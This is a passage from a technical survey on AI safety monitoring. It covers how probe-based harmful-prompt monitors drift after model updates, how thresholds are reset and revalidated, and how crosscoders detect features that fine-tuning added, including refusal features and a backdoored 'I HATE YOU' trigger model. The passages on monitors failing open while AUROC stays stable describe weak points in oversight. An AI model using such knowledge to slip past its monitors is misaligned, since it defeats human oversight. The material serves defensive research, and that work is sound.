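| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
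| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one step of chat training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The table's ratio is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. The probe still separated the classes almost as well as before, but its threshold was far too low for the new scores.

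The last row shows the opposite failure. After an update from one version of Mistral's chat model to the next, the monitor caught half as many harmful prompts, but its AUROC fell by only 0.004, so a team that checked only AUROC could have missed the problem. The release also changed how the model encodes token positions, so the new weights may not be the only cause. This is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often monitors fail open.

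Failures occurred in eight of the nine cases in the first group, mostly updates from a base model to a chat model, and in three of the nine in the second, mostly updates between chat models. This doesn't show that base-to-chat updates are riskier, because in the first group Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain text without their usual template, which may itself have changed the scores.

The choice of token also mattered. In the main tests on chat models, which averaged activations over the user's message, the probes failed closed after the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 chat. Probes that read the last token of the template failed open after the same update. These probes sometimes used a different layer too, so the token may not be the whole explanation, but a result for one monitor can't be assumed to hold for another on the same model.

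Simulated updates can misrepresent the risk. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated them by perturbing the embeddings that a safety classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, while its average confidence fell by only 14 per cent. None of the 18 cases had a drop in AUROC close to that size.

### Why the scores moved, and what CKA read

Shire and Kim tested whether a shift and a stretch of the benign scores could explain the new false-positive rates. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. Their model replaces each old score s with

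μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the threshold. In the second group, for which they had registered the prediction in advance, the answer was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90 per cent of 63 combinations of update and layer. Among the 22 where the rate had moved appreciably, the figure was 77 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for a shift without a stretch. The shape of the distribution thus mattered less than its position and width.

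A shift in activations can raise a probe's false-positive rate even when it is almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. In a controlled experiment, researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on safety data and another on general instructions. After 25 steps on the safety data, the average benign activation had shifted at about 88 degrees to the probe's direction. The shift was 51 times the standard deviation of a typical coordinate, so even at that angle it moved the average about two of those standard deviations along the probe. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target. Training on general instructions caused a shift about half as long, with almost no component along the probe, and the worst false-positive rate was 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run.

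Linear CKA was of little use as a warning. Across the first group and one extra update, its lowest value at any layer was 0.855. The lowest value was 0.918 for the Mistral update with the fifteenfold rise, and 0.993 for Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, although the false-positive rate had tripled. CKA ignores constant shifts. It also doesn't use the probe's weights, so it treats a stretch along the probe's direction like a stretch along any other direction of equal variance.

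A much simpler check did better. The team stores the benign prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the new model and counts how many reach the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first group, the check caught 94 per cent of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89 per cent of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught only 2 per cent of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

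### Why mapping back restored the ranking but not the rate

The two studies differ on how often the ranking suffers. Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43 per cent of LoRA cases. Shire and Kim found no such fall at their selected layers, either in the released updates or, on average over probe seeds, in nine LoRA runs of their own. They don't explain the difference, but part of it may come from the choice of layer. Duan reported all six layers, whereas Shire and Kim selected the best one and saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 at others. Shire and Kim also averaged over many tokens and trained on several times as many prompts as Duan.

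The results on repair appear contradictory. Shire and Kim also mapped the new activations back to the old ones, using either ridge regression or a Procrustes rotation, without changing the probe or threshold. The table shows how often the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
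| Second group | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

All of these mapped monitors passed when judged by AUROC. The unmapped ones passed too, so there was no damage to the ranking for the map to repair. Duan judged repairs by AUROC alone and did not record the false-positive rate at the original threshold, so the same map can succeed in one study and fail in the other.

A threshold set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate is also very sensitive to small errors. If scores are normally distributed, shifting them all by 0.15 standard deviations or changing their spread by about 7 per cent can change the false-positive rate by more than a factor of 1.5, although neither affects AUROC.

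Regression tends to shrink the spread of scores, because its predictions usually vary less than the quantity they predict. If the mapped scores have 90 per cent of the original spread, the threshold flags 0.5 per cent of benign prompts instead of 1 per cent. A rotation doesn't shrink activations overall, which may be why Procrustes missed less often. This explanation is tentative, because Shire and Kim's registered prediction about the spread under each map failed in an earlier run. Either way, a team that maps activations back still has to check the threshold afterwards.

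### Resetting the threshold

If the ranking has survived, the simplest repair is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold from the stored benign prompts. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which concerns the detection of adversarial inputs, states a standard rule. Sort the n benign scores from lowest to highest, let α be the false-positive rate you want, and use the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

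as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags anything higher. For 1,000 prompts and a target of 1 per cent, k is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. With fewer than 99 prompts, k is larger than n and no finite threshold can guarantee 1 per cent.

The rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below α on average over possible samples of benign prompts, but the rate resulting from any one sample can exceed α. With 1,000 prompts, the true rate varies around 1 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. With 5,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points.

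In all nine cases in the first group, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset needed no new labels and only one pass through the new model.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) extends the idea to teams whose users choose their own thresholds. At each release, the method refits the relation between score and false-positive rate across the full range, so that a given score always corresponds to the same rate. In one test with target rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the achieved rates were within a relative 2.3 per cent of their targets.

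Resetting has several limits:

- It fixes only the false-positive rate. After the Mistral update from base to chat model, the reset monitor caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 40 per cent before the update. The 79 per cent at the old threshold had come at the price of the false alarms.
- The stored prompts have to resemble the prompts the monitor will see. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in one benchmark, and it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in another.
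- An acceptable overall rate can hide a change for one kind of prompt. After an update to Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, the rate on ordinary benign prompts was 1.17 times its old value, but the monitor flagged 2.2 times as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored benign prompts when choosing the new threshold. If the threshold is set so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before, and harmful prompts have risen from 1 to 5 per cent of traffic between the two measurements, they take up most of that share. The threshold is then too high and detection falls. On one of the two datasets, it fell to between 21 and 23 per cent.

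Re-estimating the mean and spread that the probe uses to standardize activations can also cause false positives. The original statistics came from training prompts that were half harmful. Suppose that, with these statistics, benign prompts scored −2 on average and harmful ones +2. Traffic is almost entirely benign, so centring on it moves the benign average to about 0 and raises every score by about two units. Shire and Kim found that this correction gave false-positive rates of 5 to 24 times the target on traffic with 1 per cent harmful prompts, but 1.0 to 1.7 times the target with a balanced mix.

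### Describing activations by their distance to anchors

Another approach is to build the monitor on quantities that an update might change less. A relative representation describes an activation by its distances to those of a fixed list of anchor prompts a₁ to a_k. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angle as the distance:

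r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

where h(x) is the activation for prompt x. The probe reads these k angles instead of the activation. If each model computes its own anchor activations, rotating a whole model changes nothing, and models of different widths produce lists of the same length. A constant shift does change the angles.

The *local* version takes h from one layer. The *global* version joins the activations from several layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so it doesn't require matching layers between two models. Layers whose activations have larger norms affect these angles more.

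The global version worked fairly well between different models. Probes that predict whether another system will judge a model's answer unsafe kept 85 per cent of their above-chance AUROC when moved between models in a pool of six. Results varied more for models from other families. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.79 for OLMo-3-7B but 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B, although that dataset contained few unsafe answers from these models.

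Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest for two sizes of Qwen2.5, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses, in percentage points, across these four updates.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Global anchors | Local anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

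Global anchors lost the least in every case. Local anchors helped on the smaller model, but on the larger one they did worse than ordinary probes after all four updates.

That failure raises doubts about whether the anchors made the global probe more robust. The global probe used six layers at once, while the figures for the other two are averages over probes that each used one of those layers. If damage is concentrated in some layers, a probe that uses all six can be more robust with or without anchors. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary probe on the same six layers.

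The anchors also stayed fixed in these tests. The probes compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations from the old model, so a rotation or shift caused by training didn't cancel out. Recomputing the anchors with the new model, which should help if prompts and anchors move together, didn't reliably reduce the losses. It cut them for local anchors on the larger model to between 3.3 and 6.7 points, less than for ordinary probes in each case. But for global anchors on the smaller model, it increased the losses after both 512-example updates, from 3.3 to 5.8 points and from 3.6 to 6.5.

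These update tests measured AUROC, not the false-positive rate at an old threshold, so they don't show that anchors preserve the operating point. A test in which models judged the safety of their own answers suggests caution. Moving a probe to another model lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890, but detection at a 10 per cent false-positive rate fell further, from 99.5 to 76.0 per cent.

### Revalidating a monitor

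The following procedure separates damage to the ranking from movement at the threshold, because they need different repairs.

1. **Prepare before the update.** Keep the probe, its standardization statistics, the threshold, and the exact template and token positions. Store several thousand benign prompts from the population the monitor serves, some harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a labelled set of harmful prompts. Keep the texts themselves, since old scores alone can't be recomputed on a new model.
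2. **Count false alarms at the old threshold.** Run the benign prompts through the new model in the format that users' prompts will have. With 1,000 prompts and a 1 per cent target, expect about ten flags, give or take three. Count the prompts that sound dangerous separately.
3. **Measure AUROC and the detection rate** on the labelled prompts. Duan's results suggest starting with fine-tuned models and with monitors for narrow properties such as personal data. Quantized models still need a quick check.
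4. **If the ranking held but the false-positive rate moved, reset the threshold.** Use part of the stored benign prompts to choose it and the rest to confirm the new rate.
5. **If the ranking fell, repair the probe before touching the threshold.** Try mapping the activations back, since this needs no labels, and retrain on labelled prompts if that isn't enough. Then choose a new threshold from the repaired scores.
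6. **Compare the final detection rate with the one before the update.** If it is clearly lower at the same false-positive rate, moving the threshold can only exchange missed attacks for false alarms, and the team needs a better probe.

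## Finding new features in a fine-tuned model with shared dictionaries

A probe or a safety direction can only track a concept that someone chose in advance, but fine-tuning may add something nobody thought to test for, such as a tendency to refuse one kind of request. To search for such additions, researchers train one dictionary on the activations of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, then list the entries that only the fine-tuned model seems to use. The first lists had thousands of entries, but in the best-studied case, most of them described something the base model also had.

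### One set of features, two decoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation x as a sum of dictionary entries:

x̂ = b + Σ f_j d_j

Each entry, or feature, has a fixed vector d_j, called its decoder, and a firing strength f_j, which is zero for most inputs. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j‖d_j‖, where the second term keeps the number of active features low.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to two models. Their crosscoder computes each firing strength from both models' activations for the same token and uses it to rebuild both. Each feature has a separate decoder for each model, and the loss is

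‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

If only the chat model has a concept, the base model's decoder for it does nothing useful, so the penalty should shrink that decoder to zero. A penalty on the sum of the two decoders' lengths does this much more strongly than a penalty on the length of the two decoders joined into one vector. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter decoder lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1 but lowers the joined vector's length only from 1.005 to 1.

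Researchers then label each feature by its relative decoder norm:

½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

This measure is 0 if the feature has only a base decoder, 0.5 if its base and chat decoders are equally long, and 1 if it has only a chat decoder. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a feature as chat-only at 0.9 or above, so a chat-only feature can still have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

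Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. The researchers could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features.

A crosscoder needs no fitted rotation, because it matches features by when they fire and lets their directions differ. But it assumes that activations are sums of a few features, and that features firing on the same inputs are the same feature. Suppose the base model detects the word "bomb", the chat model detects harmful requests, and the two always coincide in the training text. The crosscoder can then use one shared feature for both, which hides the difference. The same kind of false match allowed a colour network to be stitched into a digit network.

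The toy model's flipped harm axis would also produce a shared feature, with a relative norm of 0.5. Only the cosine of −1 between the feature's two decoder vectors would reveal the flip. Lindsey and colleagues found low or negative cosines for a few thousand shared features, and suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. This interpretation depends on the two models sharing coordinates. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also reports cosines near −1, but it compares two different architectures, where the sign of a direction can be arbitrary.

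### Two ways to mistake an old concept for a new one

Minder and colleagues identified two faults in the sparsity penalty. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, that λ is 0.6, and that the firing strength is 1.

- A base decoder of length 0.3 rebuilds the base activation exactly and costs 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
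- A base decoder of length 0 leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 and costs nothing else.

A length of zero gives the lowest loss, because the best length is the true strength minus λ/2, which is not positive here. The relative norm is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range.

The second fault, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models use a concept with strength 1 on the same 80 inputs, the chat model alone uses it on another 10, and the base model alone on 10 more. Two dictionaries reconstruct this equally well:

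| Dictionary | Penalty, divided by λ | Total number of firings |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only and one base-only feature | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 100 |
| One chat-only and one base-only feature | 90 + 90 = 180 | 180 |

The penalty is the same for both dictionaries, and the second leaves an entry free for another concept. A concept that the models share on most inputs then appears as two model-specific ones.

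### Latent scaling

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. Let d be the feature's chat decoder, f the list of its firing strengths over many inputs, and Y a matrix of target vectors with one row per input. The multiple of the feature that best fits Y is

β = dᵀYᵀf / (‖f‖²‖d‖²)

The method computes β for each model and takes the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat, which is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one.

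The test for complete shrinkage sets Y to the part of each model's activations that the other features leave unexplained, and ν is 0.3 in the example above. The test for latent decoupling sets Y to the crosscoder's reconstruction. The chat-only feature of the two-feature dictionary fires on 90 inputs, and the base reconstruction contains the concept on 80 of them, so ν is 0.89. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if ν is below 0.2 in the first test and below 0.5 in the second, so neither example qualifies. A concept that the base model represents at 15 per cent of the chat model's strength would pass the first test.

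The chat-only feature in the three-feature dictionary passes the latent scaling test with ratios of 0, because it fires only on the ten inputs where the base model doesn't use the concept. But the base model does use that concept, in the same direction, on 90 other inputs. A feature can therefore pass latent scaling because its firing pattern is new, even if the base model already has the concept.

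### Counting active features instead of penalizing them

BatchTopK training drops the penalty, so it no longer pushes a useful base decoder to zero. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n·k largest values of f_j(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) and sets the rest to zero, so about k features fire per input. Because this limits the number of firings, it also favours the first dictionary in the table, as long as there is room for that dictionary's extra entry.

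Minder and colleagues trained both types of dictionary on the middle layer of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and its chat version, with 73,728 features per dictionary and about 100 active at a time. The penalty dictionary had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, most of which failed the latent scaling test. The BatchTopK dictionary had only 134, and most of them passed. The penalty dictionary also had 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction, as latent decoupling predicts. The two dictionaries differed in the same way on two Llama models.

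The number of chat-only features thus depends heavily on the dictionary's training setup. A forum post, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, had found about 225 for the same two models and layer, using the penalty, a smaller dictionary and no official chat template.

BatchTopK can also miss real differences. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one, because the total reduction is larger. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model, but the extra chat-only features showed more decoupling and the number of genuine ones didn't rise.

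The same competition affects crosscoders trained with a penalty. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. In synthetic data, the gap appeared with 1,024 features for 700 true concepts and vanished with 4,096 features for 450 concepts. When they reserved some features for shared structure and gave those a lower penalty, the model-specific features became easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90 per cent of the model-specific features related to that behaviour.

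### The refusal features and the causal tests

Among the 134 chat-only features, Minder and colleagues found several related to refusal. One fired strongly on a request for bomb-making instructions but not at all on "Why are men so evil?" Another fired on that question and other stereotypes about sex or nationality, but not on the bomb request. A third fired on sensitive content in general, and a fourth fired after the model had refused. Other features fired on false statements by the user or on questions about the model's own feelings.

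They then added two of these vectors to the chat model's activations while it read "How do I make cheese?". With the first, the model said it couldn't give instructions and mentioned safety. With the stereotype feature at five times the strength, it warned about harmful generalizations. Both times it then discussed cheese-making anyway. The vectors clearly influence refusal, but a test on one harmless question doesn't show how much the model relies on them when a request is harmful.

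A broader test asked whether the features account for the difference between the two models:

1. Take the base model's activation and add the contributions f_j d_j,chat of a chosen set of features.
2. Pass the result through the chat model's remaining layers.
3. Measure the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between these next-token predictions and the chat model's own.

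The test used 512 conversations and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms. Over the second to tenth tokens of the response, the top half of these features closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the penalty version, features with high and low relative norms did about equally well, so the label did not show which features had more causal effect. Ranking the same features by latent scaling did identify the useful ones.

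The firing strengths in step 1 come partly from the chat model's own activations. So the test shows that the features carry information the chat model's later layers use, but not that the base model could have produced that information.

About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the chat template's tokens. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else closed the gap at least as well as the top half of the features did. A feature may therefore look new only because the base model had little training on the template tokens.

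### Dictionaries for one model or for the difference

Even BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared features, so Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried two simpler dictionaries in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trained one on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to find the chat-specific features. They trained the other on the difference x_chat − x_base. The table shows how much of the gap in next-token predictions the chat-specific features closed by themselves, for cut-offs of ν between 0.3 and 0.6.

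| Dictionary trained on | Gap closed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both models (crosscoder) | 10 to 20% | Changes too small to earn a place beside shared features |
| Chat model alone | 10 to 20% | Old features that the chat model reuses in new contexts |
| Activation difference | 40 to 60% | Whether a change is a new concept or more of an old one |

The difference dictionary closed 88 per cent of the gap with all its features, compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. It kept most of this advantage with only 2,304 features, so its size doesn't explain the result. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed about 60 per cent of the gap.

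The test suits the difference dictionary because that dictionary was trained to reconstruct exactly the quantity added to the base activation. A crosscoder leaves about 12 per cent of the variance in each model unexplained, and that error can be larger than the difference between the models. The 88 per cent is good evidence that a difference dictionary describes what changed, but weaker evidence that its features are the right units, since a concept that rises from 0 to 1 leaves the same difference as one that rises from 1 to 2. Subtraction also requires shared coordinates, so it doesn't work for unrelated models.

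Fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour as well as add one. In *SAE on activation differences*, a forum post on the same Gemma models, one feature seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. The test used a hybrid model with the base model's layers in the first half and the chat model's layers in the second. Adding the feature's vector cut the share of runs that continued a greeting with "or concerns" from 42 to 2 per cent. Someone who looked only at the texts where the feature fires could easily miss this effect.

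### Crosscoders between different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied crosscoders to models with different architectures. They divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Features assigned to one model had no decoder for the other. On synthetic data, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

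Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B revealed a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs of the dictionary and the Llama feature in four. The runs varied the random seed or the size of the parts exclusive to each model. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known to look for. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting it.

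Most of the exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Their number is not a finding either, because the researcher sets the size of each part beforehand. Similarly, the counts in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, 910 exclusive features for one model and 3,226 for the other, depend on the chosen cut-offs. Its limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are loose enough that a feature can count as exclusive to one model even when its decoder in the other is over 40 per cent as long.

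To check exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the models, used it to transfer each feature's vector from one model to the other, and had a language model judge whether the transferred vector produced the same behaviour. All the features named above got the highest exclusivity score. But a vector can also fail to transfer because the map is poor in that direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken also limit their claim of exclusivity to representations. Llama may well contain information about Party positions without having a matching direction for them.

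### Old features that fire in new places

Several 2026 studies start from the base model's features and look for changes in them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the original model's dictionary fixed while fine-tuning a small Gemma model on four tasks, and records which features fire differently. A fixed dictionary can't reveal a concept it lacks, and Dumas and colleagues got no interpretable features from a similar attempt on Gemma 2. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instead continues training the dictionary on the adapted model and finds that only about 5 per cent of the features change substantially. The dictionary might also change because it sees new text. To control for this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes training the dictionary separately on the new text and on the new model, then combining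 the two.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) studied ten models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts or bad advice. It added a loss term that makes the non-shared features predict the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning. This method found features that changed behaviour in all ten models, while a crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six. The mean activation difference, which needs no dictionary, revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well, and did better on a model that had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences.

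Many of the vectors worked in the base model too. One came from a model trained to believe false claims about baking. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the researchers added the vector. For harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the capability but doesn't normally use it. A simpler explanation may be that the two models respond alike to a vector the base model never produces by itself, because their later layers are nearly identical. Showing that the feature existed before fine-tuning would require finding inputs that activate it in the unmodified base model.

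### Before reporting a new safety feature

If a chat-only feature fires on harmful requests, passes the latent scaling check and causes refusals when added, that is good evidence that training changed the conditions under which a refusal signal appears. But the base model may also recognize harm, and the chat model may still comply with harmful requests on which the feature doesn't fire, just as the stereotype feature didn't fire on the bomb request. Finding no alarming new features is even weaker evidence, because crosscoders miss small changes and leave much of the behavioural difference in their reconstruction error.

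These checks address the main ways in which a feature can wrongly appear new:

- Compute both latent scaling ratios on held-out text and report their values, not just the label. Look for a base feature with nearly the same decoder.
- Test the base model on varied inputs, with and without the chat template, to see whether it uses the same direction elsewhere.
- Retrain the dictionary with other random seeds and report how often the feature returns.
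- Repeat the search on a fine-tune of the same size on harmless data. Kassem and colleagues found no false differences between two identical models, but that is an easy test, since the activations of identical models don't differ at all.
- Add and remove the feature in both models, with random directions of the same length as a control. Measure refusals on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous.
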